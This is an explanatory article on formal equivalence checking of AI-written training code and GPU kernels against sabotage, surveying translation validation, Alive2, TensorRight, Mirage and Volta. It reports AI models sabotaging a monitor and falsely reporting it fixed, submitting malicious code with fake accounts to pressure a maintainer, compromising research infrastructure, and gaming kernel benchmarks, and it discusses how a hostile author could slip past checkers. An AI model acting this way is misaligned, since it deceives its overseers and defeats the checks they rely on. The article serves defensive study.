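# Formal equivalence checking as a defence against sabotage in AI-written training code

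## What equivalence checking is and why AI-written training code raises the question

Equivalence checking is a technique from formal verification, the field that uses mathematical proof to show what programs do. An equivalence checker takes two programs and either proves that they give the same output for every allowed input or finds an input on which they differ. Chip designers and compiler writers have long used it to confirm that a faster circuit or program still does what the slower one did. The trusted version is called the reference program, and it serves as the specification, a precise statement of what the changed program must do.

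Since 2025, engineers have also applied the technique to software that trains large AI models. AI systems now write much of that software, including the code that trains and tests their own successors. This creates an opportunity for sabotage, a change meant to harm the result while looking like honest work. A proof that the new code computes what the trusted code computed would hold regardless of who wrote the new code or what they intended.

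### Who writes the training code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the AI company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers code that reached production. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity, but people still have to read the code, and the company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

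OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Code for research and infrastructure was the agents' largest category of work in January, and it has grown since. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Results also varied by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's November figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

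With every model release, Anthropic repeats a test that is close to the textbook use of equivalence checking. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these as speedups of real training. Still, code that runs 52 times faster has probably changed so much that a reviewer learns little from comparing the two versions side by side, so it matters a lot how much the correctness checks rule out.

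*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes Claude models that generate training data, write research code and help assess the alignment of newer models (whether they reliably act as their developers intend). It identifies deliberately inserted bugs as one way a model could make the next generation less safe. To test their audits, the researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. One of them was asked to fix a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. It edited the functions that load the patterns the monitor flags as suspicious so that they returned empty lists, then reported the service fixed.

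Unlike that model, Claude Mythos 5 had not been trained to misbehave, but in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If that carries over to code review, which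 is an inference, then an author's explanation of a change is weak evidence about the change.

However, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants within an AI laboratory and confirmed no case of research sabotage. The models they name, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, are older than Mythos 5. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This was a security breach, not a planted bug, but it reached the systems on which training depends.

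### The parts of a training pipeline

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, by repeating one step many thousands of times. Data passes through that step's code in a fixed order, and the damage from a harmful change depends on where in that order the change occurs.

The data loader, which comes first, reads stored documents, cuts them into tokens (word fragments that the model handles as numbers), shuffles them and packs them into batches. A harmful change here could leave out examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, or let through documents that a filter should have stopped. It could also mix test questions into the training data, which would make later scores too high.

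Each batch then goes through the model, a long chain of matrix multiplications and simpler operations. On a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, these operations run as kernels, small programs that each do one piece of the arithmetic. The loss function then computes a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were. Changes at this stage can weaken the model without obvious signs, or change which of its mistakes count towards the loss.

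The pipeline uses the loss to compute the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Software usually derives the gradient code automatically, but where speed matters, a person or an agent writes the gradient kernels separately. A fault in one of these kernels pushes the parameters the wrong way but leaves the predictions on the current batch correct, so a check of predictions alone would miss it.

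The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. In the simplest version,

new θ = θ − η · g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Real optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients. Tampering here could slow learning, make a long run unstable or hold some of the parameters still.

A frontier model is too big for one GPU, so another layer of code splits the parameters and batches across many machines and combines the results. If N machines each process an equal share of a batch, the combined gradient should be the average of their gradients, (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N, which is what one large enough machine would have computed. If the code sums the gradients instead of averaging them, or one group of machines misses an update, the training changes even though every kernel is correct.

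The evaluation harness runs the model on test tasks and computes its score. A false score misleads the people who decide whether to release the model, or whether it is safe enough to help build the next one, but it doesn't change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, scores act as rewards during training, so the scoring code also shapes the model.

Some parts of training code are easier to prove equivalent than others. The model, loss, gradient and optimizer do arithmetic on arrays whose sizes the engineers know beforehand. Data loaders and harnesses read files, call other programs and depend on random numbers, so even defining "the same output" for them takes some work.

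### The same output for every input

Let f be the reference program and g the changed one. They are equivalent if

for all x, f(x) = g(x)

where x ranges over the allowed inputs. Somebody has to decide which inputs those are, what counts as output, and whether two numbers that differ in the ninth decimal place are equal.

Differential testing checks the same claim on a sample of inputs. An engineer runs both programs on each input and compares the outputs. This can miss a difference even in very simple code. Let x be a 32-bit whole number, so it lies between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. The reference program f computes x + 1 and returns 1 if the result is greater than x, and 0 otherwise. The "optimized" program g skips the arithmetic and always returns 1.

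That change alters the result for one input, though it looks safe because x + 1 is greater than x in ordinary arithmetic. On a machine whose integers wrap around, adding 1 to the largest number gives the smallest, so f(2,147,483,647) is 0 and g(2,147,483,647) is 1. The two functions agree on the other 4,294,967,295 inputs.

A test with a million random inputs has roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad one. Here an engineer could instead test all four billion inputs, because each call is trivial and the whole run takes a few seconds. With two such numbers as input, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second, and a kernel can take arrays of millions of numbers.

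### How a checker covers inputs that nobody runs

Symbolic execution avoids the counting problem by running a program on variables instead of numbers, so each output is a formula over the inputs. Where the program branches, it follows both branches and records the condition for each. The result is "1 if x + 1 > x, otherwise 0" for the toy reference program and "1" for the optimized one.

The checker then turns the claim around and looks for a violation:

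is there an x such that f(x) ≠ g(x)?

This formula goes to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays can be satisfied. If no x satisfies the formula, the two programs are equivalent on all allowed inputs. If some x does, the solver returns it as a counterexample, an input on which the programs differ. For the toy pair, it would return 2,147,483,647. A solver can also stop without an answer or take too long to be practical.

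A counterexample is easy to confirm by running both programs on it and comparing their outputs. A successful check is harder to confirm. It produces a certificate, along with any evidence another program needs to recheck it. The certificate covers only the inputs that someone allowed. For example, if two programs differ only when x exceeds one million, they will pass the check if an engineer declares that x never exceeds that value.

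A checker is sound if it never accepts two programs that differ under its model of them. A sound checker can therefore still accept programs that behave differently on a real machine. For example, if a checker treats x as an integer with no upper limit, x + 1 is always greater than x, so the checker accepts the toy pair even though the two programs disagree on the machine. Fractions cause the same problem because computers round them, while many checkers prove only real-number equivalence, which treats arithmetic as exact.

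A checker is complete if it accepts every equivalent pair in a stated class of programs. Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, since a checker can be sound by rejecting every pair or complete by accepting every pair. Unsoundness is the worse failing against sabotage, because a saboteur needs to get only one bad change through. Incompleteness mostly wastes honest authors' time, but it also weakens security, because people will probably start making exceptions if a checker rejects too much good code.

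### Why no checker works for all programs

No equivalence checker can be sound and complete for all programs and also finish every time. Suppose one existed, and take any program P and an input for it. Let f run P on that input and then return 0, and let g return 0 immediately. The two are equivalent if P eventually stops, but not if P runs forever, because f then never returns. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. General equivalence is therefore undecidable.

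The theorem covers all possible programs, but much useful code is more restricted. A program without loops always stops. So does one whose loops run a known number of times, since a checker can write out each repetition to get a program without loops. If the inputs also have a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many of them, so a checker could in principle decide whether two such programs are equivalent by trying every input. This can take too long in practice. SMT solvers are often much faster, but no known method is fast on every pair of such programs.

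Equivalence can also be checked for programs that only add and multiply, a fixed number of times. Each output of such a program is a polynomial in the inputs, and over the real numbers two polynomials agree everywhere exactly when their coefficients match after expansion. So a checker can accept (a + b) · c as a replacement for a · c + b · c without trying any values. Matrix multiplication at a fixed size belongs to this class, which is useful because training consists largely of matrix multiplications. Exponentials and comparisons need additional methods. An ordinary data loader fits neither class as written, because it reads files of unknown length and calls outside libraries.

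### Bugs by accident and bugs by choice

Developers built most checkers to catch honest mistakes and tested them on those, and the same is true of other kinds of review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, it concluded that this reviewer would have flagged about one in three of them. That figure is useful for judging how well the reviewer catches accidental bugs by good engineers, but not how well it would catch sabotage by an author who knows how it works and can keep rewriting a bug until it passes.

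If a fraction p of the inputs exposes a bug, then n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A saboteur can choose p, which is left to chance in an accidental bug. In the toy example p is one in 4.3 billion, but an experienced tester might well have found the bug anyway, because accidental errors tend to occur at extremes such as the largest integer and testers routinely try those. A saboteur can put the difference at some other input.

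A sound proof covers all the allowed inputs, including ones no tester would think of, so a saboteur can no longer hide harmful behaviour in an untested one. The harm could still depend on inputs that the specification excludes, or stay within the tolerance, which is the largest numerical difference that a comparison counts as agreement. It could be in code that nobody submitted to the checker, or exploit a bug in the checker. It could also be in the reference program already, in which case a program proved equivalent would contain it too.

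Even a 100% catch rate on accidental bugs does not show that a method would catch sabotage. The rate is an average over mistakes people happen to make, while a saboteur looks for a flaw the method would miss. Any estimate for hostile code based on that rate is therefore an inference.

Whether equivalence checking could defend a training pipeline therefore depends on three things. The first is what people can specify, since many changes to training code are supposed to alter its behaviour and so have no reference program to match. The second is how far checking scales, from one kernel to a run across thousands of machines. The third is what a saboteur who knows the checker could still get past it with a valid certificate.

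## How machine-found program optimizations are verified

An optimization is easy to specify because it should make a program faster without changing its results, so the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, make many of these changes automatically, and some are wrong. Researchers have spent almost thirty years building tools to catch these errors.

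### Checking the result, not the optimizer

In principle, someone could prove that a compiler is correct for every program it might ever receive. In 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation*, pointed out that even a minor revision of the compiler would then mean redoing the proof, which discourages developers from improving it. They proposed checking each translation after the compiler has produced it, and called this translation validation. For a single optimization it works as follows:

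1. Save the function as it was before the optimization and as it is afterwards.
2. Turn both versions into formulas by symbolic execution.
3. Ask an SMT solver for an input on which the two formulas give different outputs.
4. Accept the new version if no such input exists. If the solver finds one, reject the new version and report the counterexample.

Such a check covers two functions, often short ones, while a proof about the optimizer would have to cover all of its code and every possible input program. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, had about 2.6 million lines of code when Lopes, Lee and colleagues described their checker in *Alive2* (2021), and they called a full proof for it impractical. Translation validation also does not depend on how the optimizer produced its output, so it can be used on code from a language model, even though nobody knows how to prove that a language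 model always writes correct code.

Pnueli and his co-authors applied the idea to a compiler that translated SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their inputs, into C. Their checker consisted of a complicated analyzer, which searched for a proof or a counterexample, and a much simpler program, which rechecked any proof the analyzer found. The simpler program was meant to be small enough that a person could confirm it was correct more or less by reading it.

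Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the method to a compiler in everyday use, the GNU C compiler. His checker compared the program before and after each stage of compilation, without any help from the compiler, and handled programs as large as the Linux kernel. Building it took about as much effort as writing one stage of a compiler. It made compilation four times slower, and for some optimizations it raised a false alarm in about 10% of functions.

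Loops are the hard part, because a checker can't write out every repetition of a loop whose length it doesn't know. In one of Necula's examples, a program fills an array with the values g · i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The optimizer replaces the multiplication with a running total r, which starts at 3 and grows by g on each pass. The checker guesses that r = g · i + 3 on every pass, then confirms it in two steps. The equation holds at the start, because g · 0 + 3 = 3. If it holds on one pass it also holds on the next, because

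r + g = (g · i + 3) + g = g · (i + 1) + 3

So the two loops agree however long they run. The argument assumes that writing to the array never overwrites g. Necula notes that this could be false, since nothing stops i from running past the end of the array, but his checker makes the assumption anyway, as many C compilers do. That is reasonable for finding compiler bugs, but it would be riskier with a hostile author, who could look for code that breaks an assumption the checker never tests. This last point is an inference, since Necula did not have hostile authors in mind.

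### Refinement and the model of arithmetic

Suppose an optimizer replaces x · 2 / 2 with x. This is correct for every x in the ordinary integers, which have no largest value.

Now suppose x is an 8-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −128 to 127, and that results outside this range wrap around. At x = 100, doubling gives 200, which wraps to −56, and halving that gives −28, but the optimized program returns 100. The replacement is wrong for the 128 of 256 possible inputs whose double doesn't fit in the range. As with x + 1 > x, a solver that treats x as an unbounded integer would miss this error.

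A third possibility is that the result of signed overflow is undefined, as it is in C and some other languages. The original program may then do anything at x = 100, including return 100.

| Model of arithmetic | x · 2 / 2 at x = 100 | May x replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded integers | 100 | Yes |
| 8-bit, wrapping | −28 | No |
| 8-bit, overflow undefined | Anything | Yes |

In the last row the two programs are not equivalent, because one allows many results and the other only one. The relation between them is called refinement. A new program g refines an old program f if

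for all x, the possible behaviours of g(x) are among the possible behaviours of f(x)

Refinement means that the new program may do only what the old one allowed. Unlike equivalence, it can hold in one direction but not the other. Lopes and Regehr illustrate this in *Alive2 Part 1* with a function that divides x by y. Division by zero is undefined in LLVM, so a version that returns 8888 whenever y is zero refines the original. The reverse change is not a refinement, because it would replace a definite answer with an undefined one.

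Compilers need this freedom because they routinely exploit undefined behaviour, and a checker that didn't allow it would reject many legitimate optimizations. But a hostile author could use the same freedom for sabotage. The 8888 could be any number the author chose, and on those inputs the new program could do something harmful and still pass. This is an inference from the definition, and it suggests removing undefined behaviour from the reference program before the check. If the reference program also allows only one result for each input, refinement and equivalence are the same.

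### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Alive2 checks refinement for pairs of functions in LLVM's intermediate language, where LLVM does most of its optimizing. Lopes and colleagues ran it on the compiler's own unit tests, most of which were passing, and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. The tests had missed these bugs because they checked little. According to Lopes and Regehr, a test for replacing a division with a bit shift might only check for a shift in the output, whereas Alive2 compares the two functions on all inputs.

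One bug involved the sum of four signed 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d. LLVM reordered it to (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could do two additions at once. The code carried a flag that makes the result undefined if any addition overflows. With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the original order gives 0, then 100, then 0, and never overflows. The new order begins with 100 + 100 = 200, which overflows because the largest signed 8-bit number is 127. Reordering a sum is harmless in ordinary arithmetic and is one of the most common ways to speed up numerical code.

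Lopes and colleagues also used Alive2 while compiling five ordinary programs, and limited the solver to one minute per query. Each pair counted in the table is a function before and after an optimization, or a short run of them, changed it.

| Program | Changed pairs (approx.) | Proved | Refuted | Out of time or memory | Unsupported features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
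| gzip | 2,600 | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 12,200 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |

Alive2 proved equivalence for 5,364 of about 24,400 pairs (22%). Even among pairs without features it couldn't handle, it proved just under half. Most of the 84 refuted pairs came from a single faulty transformation. Giving Alive2 five minutes instead of one raised the number of proofs by less than 5%.

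These figures are from 2021, but any checker has to deal with undecided cases. When a compiler wrote the code, the team can accept undecided changes because the compiler is probably right. If the author may be hostile, accepting them would let a saboteur slip in any code that is too hard for the solver. Rejecting them is the safe policy, but at Alive2's rates it would also reject most honest work.

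Alive2 can also accept a wrong optimization. It checks only a fixed number of passes through each loop and misses any difference that first appears later, so it is not sound, in the sense used here, for programs with longer loops. Its designers chose this limit because they wanted a tool with no false alarms that developers would use. In a test on 36 known LLVM bugs picked at random, it caught 29. Five of the seven misses came from a simplification in how it models memory, one from a loop that needed about 65,000 passes to finish, and one from an infinite loop. The paper describes all of these limits, so a saboteur could learn them too.

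### Proving a rewrite rule for every size

Training code works mostly on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of axes (one for a vector, two for a matrix). Machine-learning compilers represent a computation as a data-flow graph and speed it up by replacing parts of the graph with equivalent parts. Some compilers, called superoptimizers, search through large numbers of equivalent programs for the fastest. The result can look nothing like the original program, so superoptimizers need a way to certify that the two are equivalent.

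One way to verify an optimization is to prove each replacement rule once, for tensors of every size, and then reuse it. TASO, an early superoptimizer for tensor programs, built its rules from basic identities, or axioms. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that TASO's developers had verified these axioms only on small tensors of particular sizes, and gives an example of a rule that such a check would wrongly approve.

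The rule's left side keeps the first half of a tensor along every axis, and its right side keeps every second entry along every axis, starting with the first. Both sides then set to zero every entry whose index, counting from 0, is at least 1 on every axis. On a vector (a, b, c, d), the left side keeps (a, b), the right side keeps (a, c), and both end up as (a, 0), so the rule is correct for vectors. On a 4 × 4 matrix, each side keeps a 2 × 2 matrix and sets only its bottom-right entry to zero. The top-right entry remains, and it comes from column 1 of the original matrix on the left side but column 2 on the right, so the rule is wrong for matrices. It is also wrong for tensors with more axes.

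Arora and colleagues' TensorRight system handles tensors of any size by treating a tensor as an unknown function from positions to numbers. The solver looks for any position, in a tensor of any size, where the two sides of a rule differ. To cover any number of axes, Arora and colleagues proved that each rule in their language has a number k such that the rule is always correct if it is correct for up to k axes. TensorRight computes k and checks each case up to it.

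TensorRight was tested on 175 rules from XLA, the compiler used by the machine-learning framework JAX. It could express 121 of these rules and proved 115, nearly all in under a second each. TASO could express 14 and verify 6, and a later system called PET could express 18 and verify 16. TensorRight's language can't express some of the rules because they use operations like reshape, which depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory.

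Proof can also allow optimizations that careful engineers would otherwise avoid. XLA's developers rely on unit tests and often restrict their rules to be safe. In a comment on one padding rule, they write that they "cowardly refuse to think about" the general case. TensorRight proved a version of the rule that covers it.

Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axon*, do without a list of rules. Their superoptimizer, published in June 2026 for Amazon's Trainium chips, tries moving one operation past its neighbour and asks a solver whether the result stays the same. Like TensorRight, it checks this for tensors of unbounded size. One of its discoveries concerns a step that is common in language models, in which the program multiplies each row i of a matrix X by a scaling factor rᵢ and then multiplies the result by a matrix W. Each entry of the result is

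Σⱼ (rᵢ · xᵢⱼ) · wⱼₖ = rᵢ · Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · wⱼₖ

Since rᵢ is the same for the whole row, it can move outside the sum. The chip can then compute the scaling factors and the matrix product at the same time. Axon also uses the solver to check that the chip instructions it picks do what each operation requires, so the proof applies to something closer to the code that runs.

### Chains of proved rewrites

With a set of proved rules, an optimizer can justify a large change as a series of small ones. If every step preserves the result, so does the whole chain. For x · 2 / 2 the chain might be

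(x · 2) / 2 → x · (2 / 2) → x · 1 → x

The first step uses the rule (x · y) / z = x · (y / z). Integer division drops the remainder, so for integers the rule requires that z divide y exactly. Otherwise (3 · 1) / 2 gives 1 while 3 · (1 / 2) gives 0. In wrapping 8-bit arithmetic, the rule fails even when z divides y exactly, for example when x = 100, and a single wrong rule can invalidate every chain that uses it.

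Finding a chain can take a long search because the rules can be applied in many orders. Some tools use e-graphs, which store many equivalent versions of a program compactly by grouping the parts that are equal. Checking a finished chain is much easier, because a short program only has to confirm that each step's rule fits and that its precondition holds. An AI model could therefore do the search and submit the chain along with its code, and nobody would have to trust the model. Pnueli and colleagues used their small proof checker for the same reason.

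However, failing to find a chain does not prove that a change is wrong. TASO and two later systems use 91 hand-written rules, and Kothari and colleagues report that none of them supports the row-scaling change above, although it is correct. A failed search also gives no counterexample, so a reviewer would have no quick way to tell whether the change is harmful or the list is just missing a rule.

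### Testing at random points

The third method goes back to running both programs on sample inputs, but with a mathematical guarantee. It works for programs whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs, and it does the arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind of finite field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and every result wraps around at p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 · 5 = 1. Division also works (1 / 3 = 5), and nothing is rounded.

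Take the reference program (a + b) · c and a wrong replacement, a · c + b. Their difference is b · c − b, or b · (c − 1), which is zero only if b = 0 or c = 1. With 7 elements in the field, that happens for 13 of the 49 combinations of b and c, so one random test misses the error 27% of the time. A larger field makes this much rarer. The general result is the Schwartz–Zippel bound. If P is a nonzero polynomial of degree d and r is a random point with coordinates from a field F of |F| elements, then

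Pr[P(r) = 0] ≤ d / |F|

In the example, d is 2, so the bound is 2/7, or 29%. With d = 10 and |F| = 2³¹, the bound is about 5 in a billion.

Random testing did badly on x + 1 > x because an arbitrary program can be wrong on a single input out of billions. But two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point in a large field, so a saboteur can't hide a rare trigger in one.

Real tensor programs also use division and exponentials, which are not polynomials. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extends the test to cover them. Mirage is a superoptimizer that searches for fast versions of GPU programs and uses the test to discard wrong ones quickly. The extended test applies to programs built from division, exponentials and operations such as matrix multiplication, with at most one exponential on any path from input to output. It uses two fields, one for ordinary values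 and one for values inside exponents.

This extension makes each test much less conclusive. If the difference between two programs contains k terms with different exponents, a single test can miss it with probability up to about 1 − 1/k. For k = 100 that is 99%, and reducing the chance of a miss to one in a billion takes roughly 2,100 tests. Equivalent programs always pass, and enough tests can make the chance of a miss as small as desired.

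However, the guarantee holds only for large primes and repeated tests, and the version of Mirage in the paper uses neither. It runs a single test with the primes 227 and 113, which are small enough to be fast on a GPU. The theorem requires d · k⁴ to be less than the second prime, so with 113 it covers at most three exponential terms. Even for a plain polynomial of degree 10, the Schwartz–Zippel bound on the chance that a wrong program passes is 4.4% in a field of 227 elements. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong programs could pass. They had seen none do so in practice and planned to add a stricter check for the program finally selected.

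In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, which introduces a checker called Volta, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that the identity test behind Mirage lacks provable soundness. They write that the proof of its underlying lemma works only when the coefficients are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients), which excludes numbers like π. Computers store constants as fractions, which are algebraic, so in practice this gap may matter less than the small primes and the single test. Still, a checker meant to stop sabotage should have a proof that covers everything it accepts.

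If the code's author may be hostile, the checker should also draw its test points after the code is submitted, in a way the author can't predict. The Schwartz–Zippel bound assumes that the programs are fixed first and the points are then drawn at random. It doesn't apply if the author knows the points in advance, because for any list of points some nonzero polynomial is zero at all of them. The prime p should be chosen the same way, because a difference whose coefficients are all multiples of p is zero modulo p. These precautions are an inference, because Mirage only had to check candidates from its own search, which wasn't designed to fool the checker.

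Retries also raise the chance that a wrong version gets through. If each wrong version had a 4.4% chance of passing, submitting 16 would give an author about an even chance of getting at least one through. If the chance were 5 in a billion, a million attempts would give only about a 0.5% chance. Random testing could be a strong defence for the programs it covers if each attempt is tested at fresh points and the field is large enough.

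### Optimizations written by language models

Driscoll and colleagues used Volta to check four GPU kernels written by language models against simple reference programs. All four passed, each in under a minute. One was a convolution, an operation common in image models, that a model had reworked over 13 rounds until it ran at about 1.8 times the speed of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. The other three were matrix multiplications written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had also written and run its own tests.

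Four kernels are too few to estimate how often such code is wrong, and none was written to hide a flaw. But the results show that a language model can rewrite a program heavily and a checker can still prove the new version correct. While checking the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues also found code that read past the end of an array. It ran without error on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, so ordinary tests would have passed it, but Volta reported the fault.

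## Checking rewritten GPU kernels

Kernels suit equivalence checking better than any other part of a training pipeline. AI systems already rewrite them for speed, and each rewrite has a slow version to compare with, usually a few lines of PyTorch. Kernels also use a limited range of mathematics. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports that a few dozen operations account for nearly all the computation in a large language model, and that engineers write the same ones again for each new chip, number format and library. Most kernels only turn input tensors into output tensors, so it is clear what "the same output" means. If a checker can't stop a hostile author from sabotaging kernels, it probably can't prevent sabotage in the messier parts of the pipeline.

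### Threads, barriers and data races

A GPU runs a kernel as thousands of threads at once. All threads execute the same code, but each uses its own number to pick its share of the data. Threads come in blocks of up to about a thousand. Threads in the same block can exchange results through shared memory, a small, fast store that other blocks cannot access. Within a block, every 32 threads form a warp, and threads in a warp can also pass values to each other directly.

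Threads run at different speeds, so one thread may try to read a number before another has written it. A barrier prevents this by holding every thread in the block until all of them have reached it. A missing barrier can cause a data race, in which two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it.

Tests often miss races because a particular GPU may always run the threads in a harmless order. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that could pass every test with one barrier missing. On other hardware, or after a driver update, one thread could overwrite data that another was still reading.

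### What tests miss

The standard benchmark for AI-written kernels, KernelBench, uses differential testing. It gives the model a PyTorch program to speed up, then compares the outputs of the original and the rewrite on random inputs, with a tolerance of about 0.01.

AI agents have found ways to cheat on tests of the kernels they write. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) mentions kernels that copy the reference program's output instead of computing anything, and kernels that leave out barriers to save time. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis in which kernels that passed KernelBench's checks showed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Without the affected tasks, the reported average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. These agents wanted a high score and did not intend harm, but they were searching for whatever the test would accept, so their behaviour is probably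 closer to a saboteur's than an honest programmer's mistakes are.

Tests also miss ordinary bugs. Vu and Tan examined 2,408 kernels from 41 projects with RACER, an equivalence checker they built, and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. They estimate that even an ideal differential test could have found only 47. Some bugs appear only on very particular inputs. One kernel was supposed to zero every number from −0.5 to 0.5, inclusive, but it left 0.5 unchanged.

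Others involve memory that the test never checks. A kernel in one library added its results to uncleared memory, which often holds zeros during a test but can hold anything in production. Another wrote past the end of its output tensor, where it could damage other data while its output stayed correct.

Six of the bugs caused errors small enough to fall within the tolerance. In one of them, the kernel stored r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and later had to recover v from r. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel used 1/r² + ε, which gives v + 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the result is 1.00002 instead of 1. Vu and Tan warn that such an error could build up over millions of training steps and make training fail.

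### Two ways to compute softmax

Driscoll and colleagues explain their checker, Volta, with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Language models use it to decide how much attention to give each earlier token. For three inputs the definition is

yᵢ = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃)

The plain kernel follows this directly. Thread i computes e^xᵢ and writes it to shared memory. After a barrier, every thread adds up the stored values and divides its own by the total. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 20.086, which add up to 30.193, so the outputs are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

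FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention, has a streaming version. It reads the inputs one at a time and keeps only two numbers, the largest input so far (m) and a running total (d). When a new input v arrives, the kernel computes

new m = max(m, v)

new d = d · e^(m − new m) + e^(v − new m)

The factor e^(m − new m) rescales the old total to the new maximum. Starting from m = −∞ and d = 0, the same three inputs give:

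| Input read | m | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 · e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.368 · e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.503 |

Each output is then e^(xᵢ − m) / d. The first is e⁻² / 1.503 = 0.090, the second is e⁻¹ / 1.503 = 0.245 and the third is 1 / 1.503 = 0.665. All three are the same as before.

To cover all inputs, Volta runs both kernels on variables. Write M₂ for max(x₁, x₂) and M₃ for max(M₂, x₃). The streaming kernel's total comes out as

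d = (e^(x₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂)) · e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃)

Because e^a · e^b = e^(a + b), M₂ cancels:

d = e^(x₁ − M₃) + e^(x₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃) = (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃) · e^(−M₃)

The numerator, e^(xᵢ − M₃), contains the same factor e^(−M₃), so that factor cancels too, leaving the plain formula. The cancellation doesn't depend on M₃ being the largest input, so Volta doesn't have to consider which input is largest.

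To make such comparisons automatic, Volta expands the difference between two formulas into a sum of terms, each a polynomial times an exponential:

p₁ · e^h₁ + p₂ · e^h₂ + … + pₘ · e^hₘ

Driscoll and colleagues proved that if the exponents h are different polynomials without constant terms, this sum is zero for all inputs only when every coefficient p is zero. Roughly, the fastest-growing exponential eventually outgrows all the others, so they cannot cancel it and its coefficient must be zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. Volta therefore only has to check whether every coefficient is zero and, unlike Mirage, needs no random test points.

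This equivalence holds for real numbers, but on actual hardware the two kernels can give very different results. The number e^89 is too large for the usual 32-bit format, so the plain kernel fails on an input of 89. The streaming kernel handles it because it never raises e to a positive power.

### Why one order of threads is enough

A kernel's threads can interleave in an enormous number of orders. Three threads with four steps each can interleave in 34,650 ways, and a real kernel has thousands of threads. Volta tries only one order, running each thread until it reaches a barrier and then moving on to the next. It records every shared memory location that a thread reads or writes. If two threads use the same location without a barrier between them and at least one of them writes, Volta reports a race and stops.

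If Volta finds no race, the order in which different threads take their steps doesn't affect the result, a property called confluence. Two neighbouring steps by different threads either use different memory locations or both only read, so swapping them changes nothing, and enough swaps turn any order into any other. Driscoll and colleagues confirmed their proof of confluence with Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the plain softmax kernel, removing the barrier would let thread 0 read thread 1's exponential before thread 1 had written it, and Volta would report this as a race.

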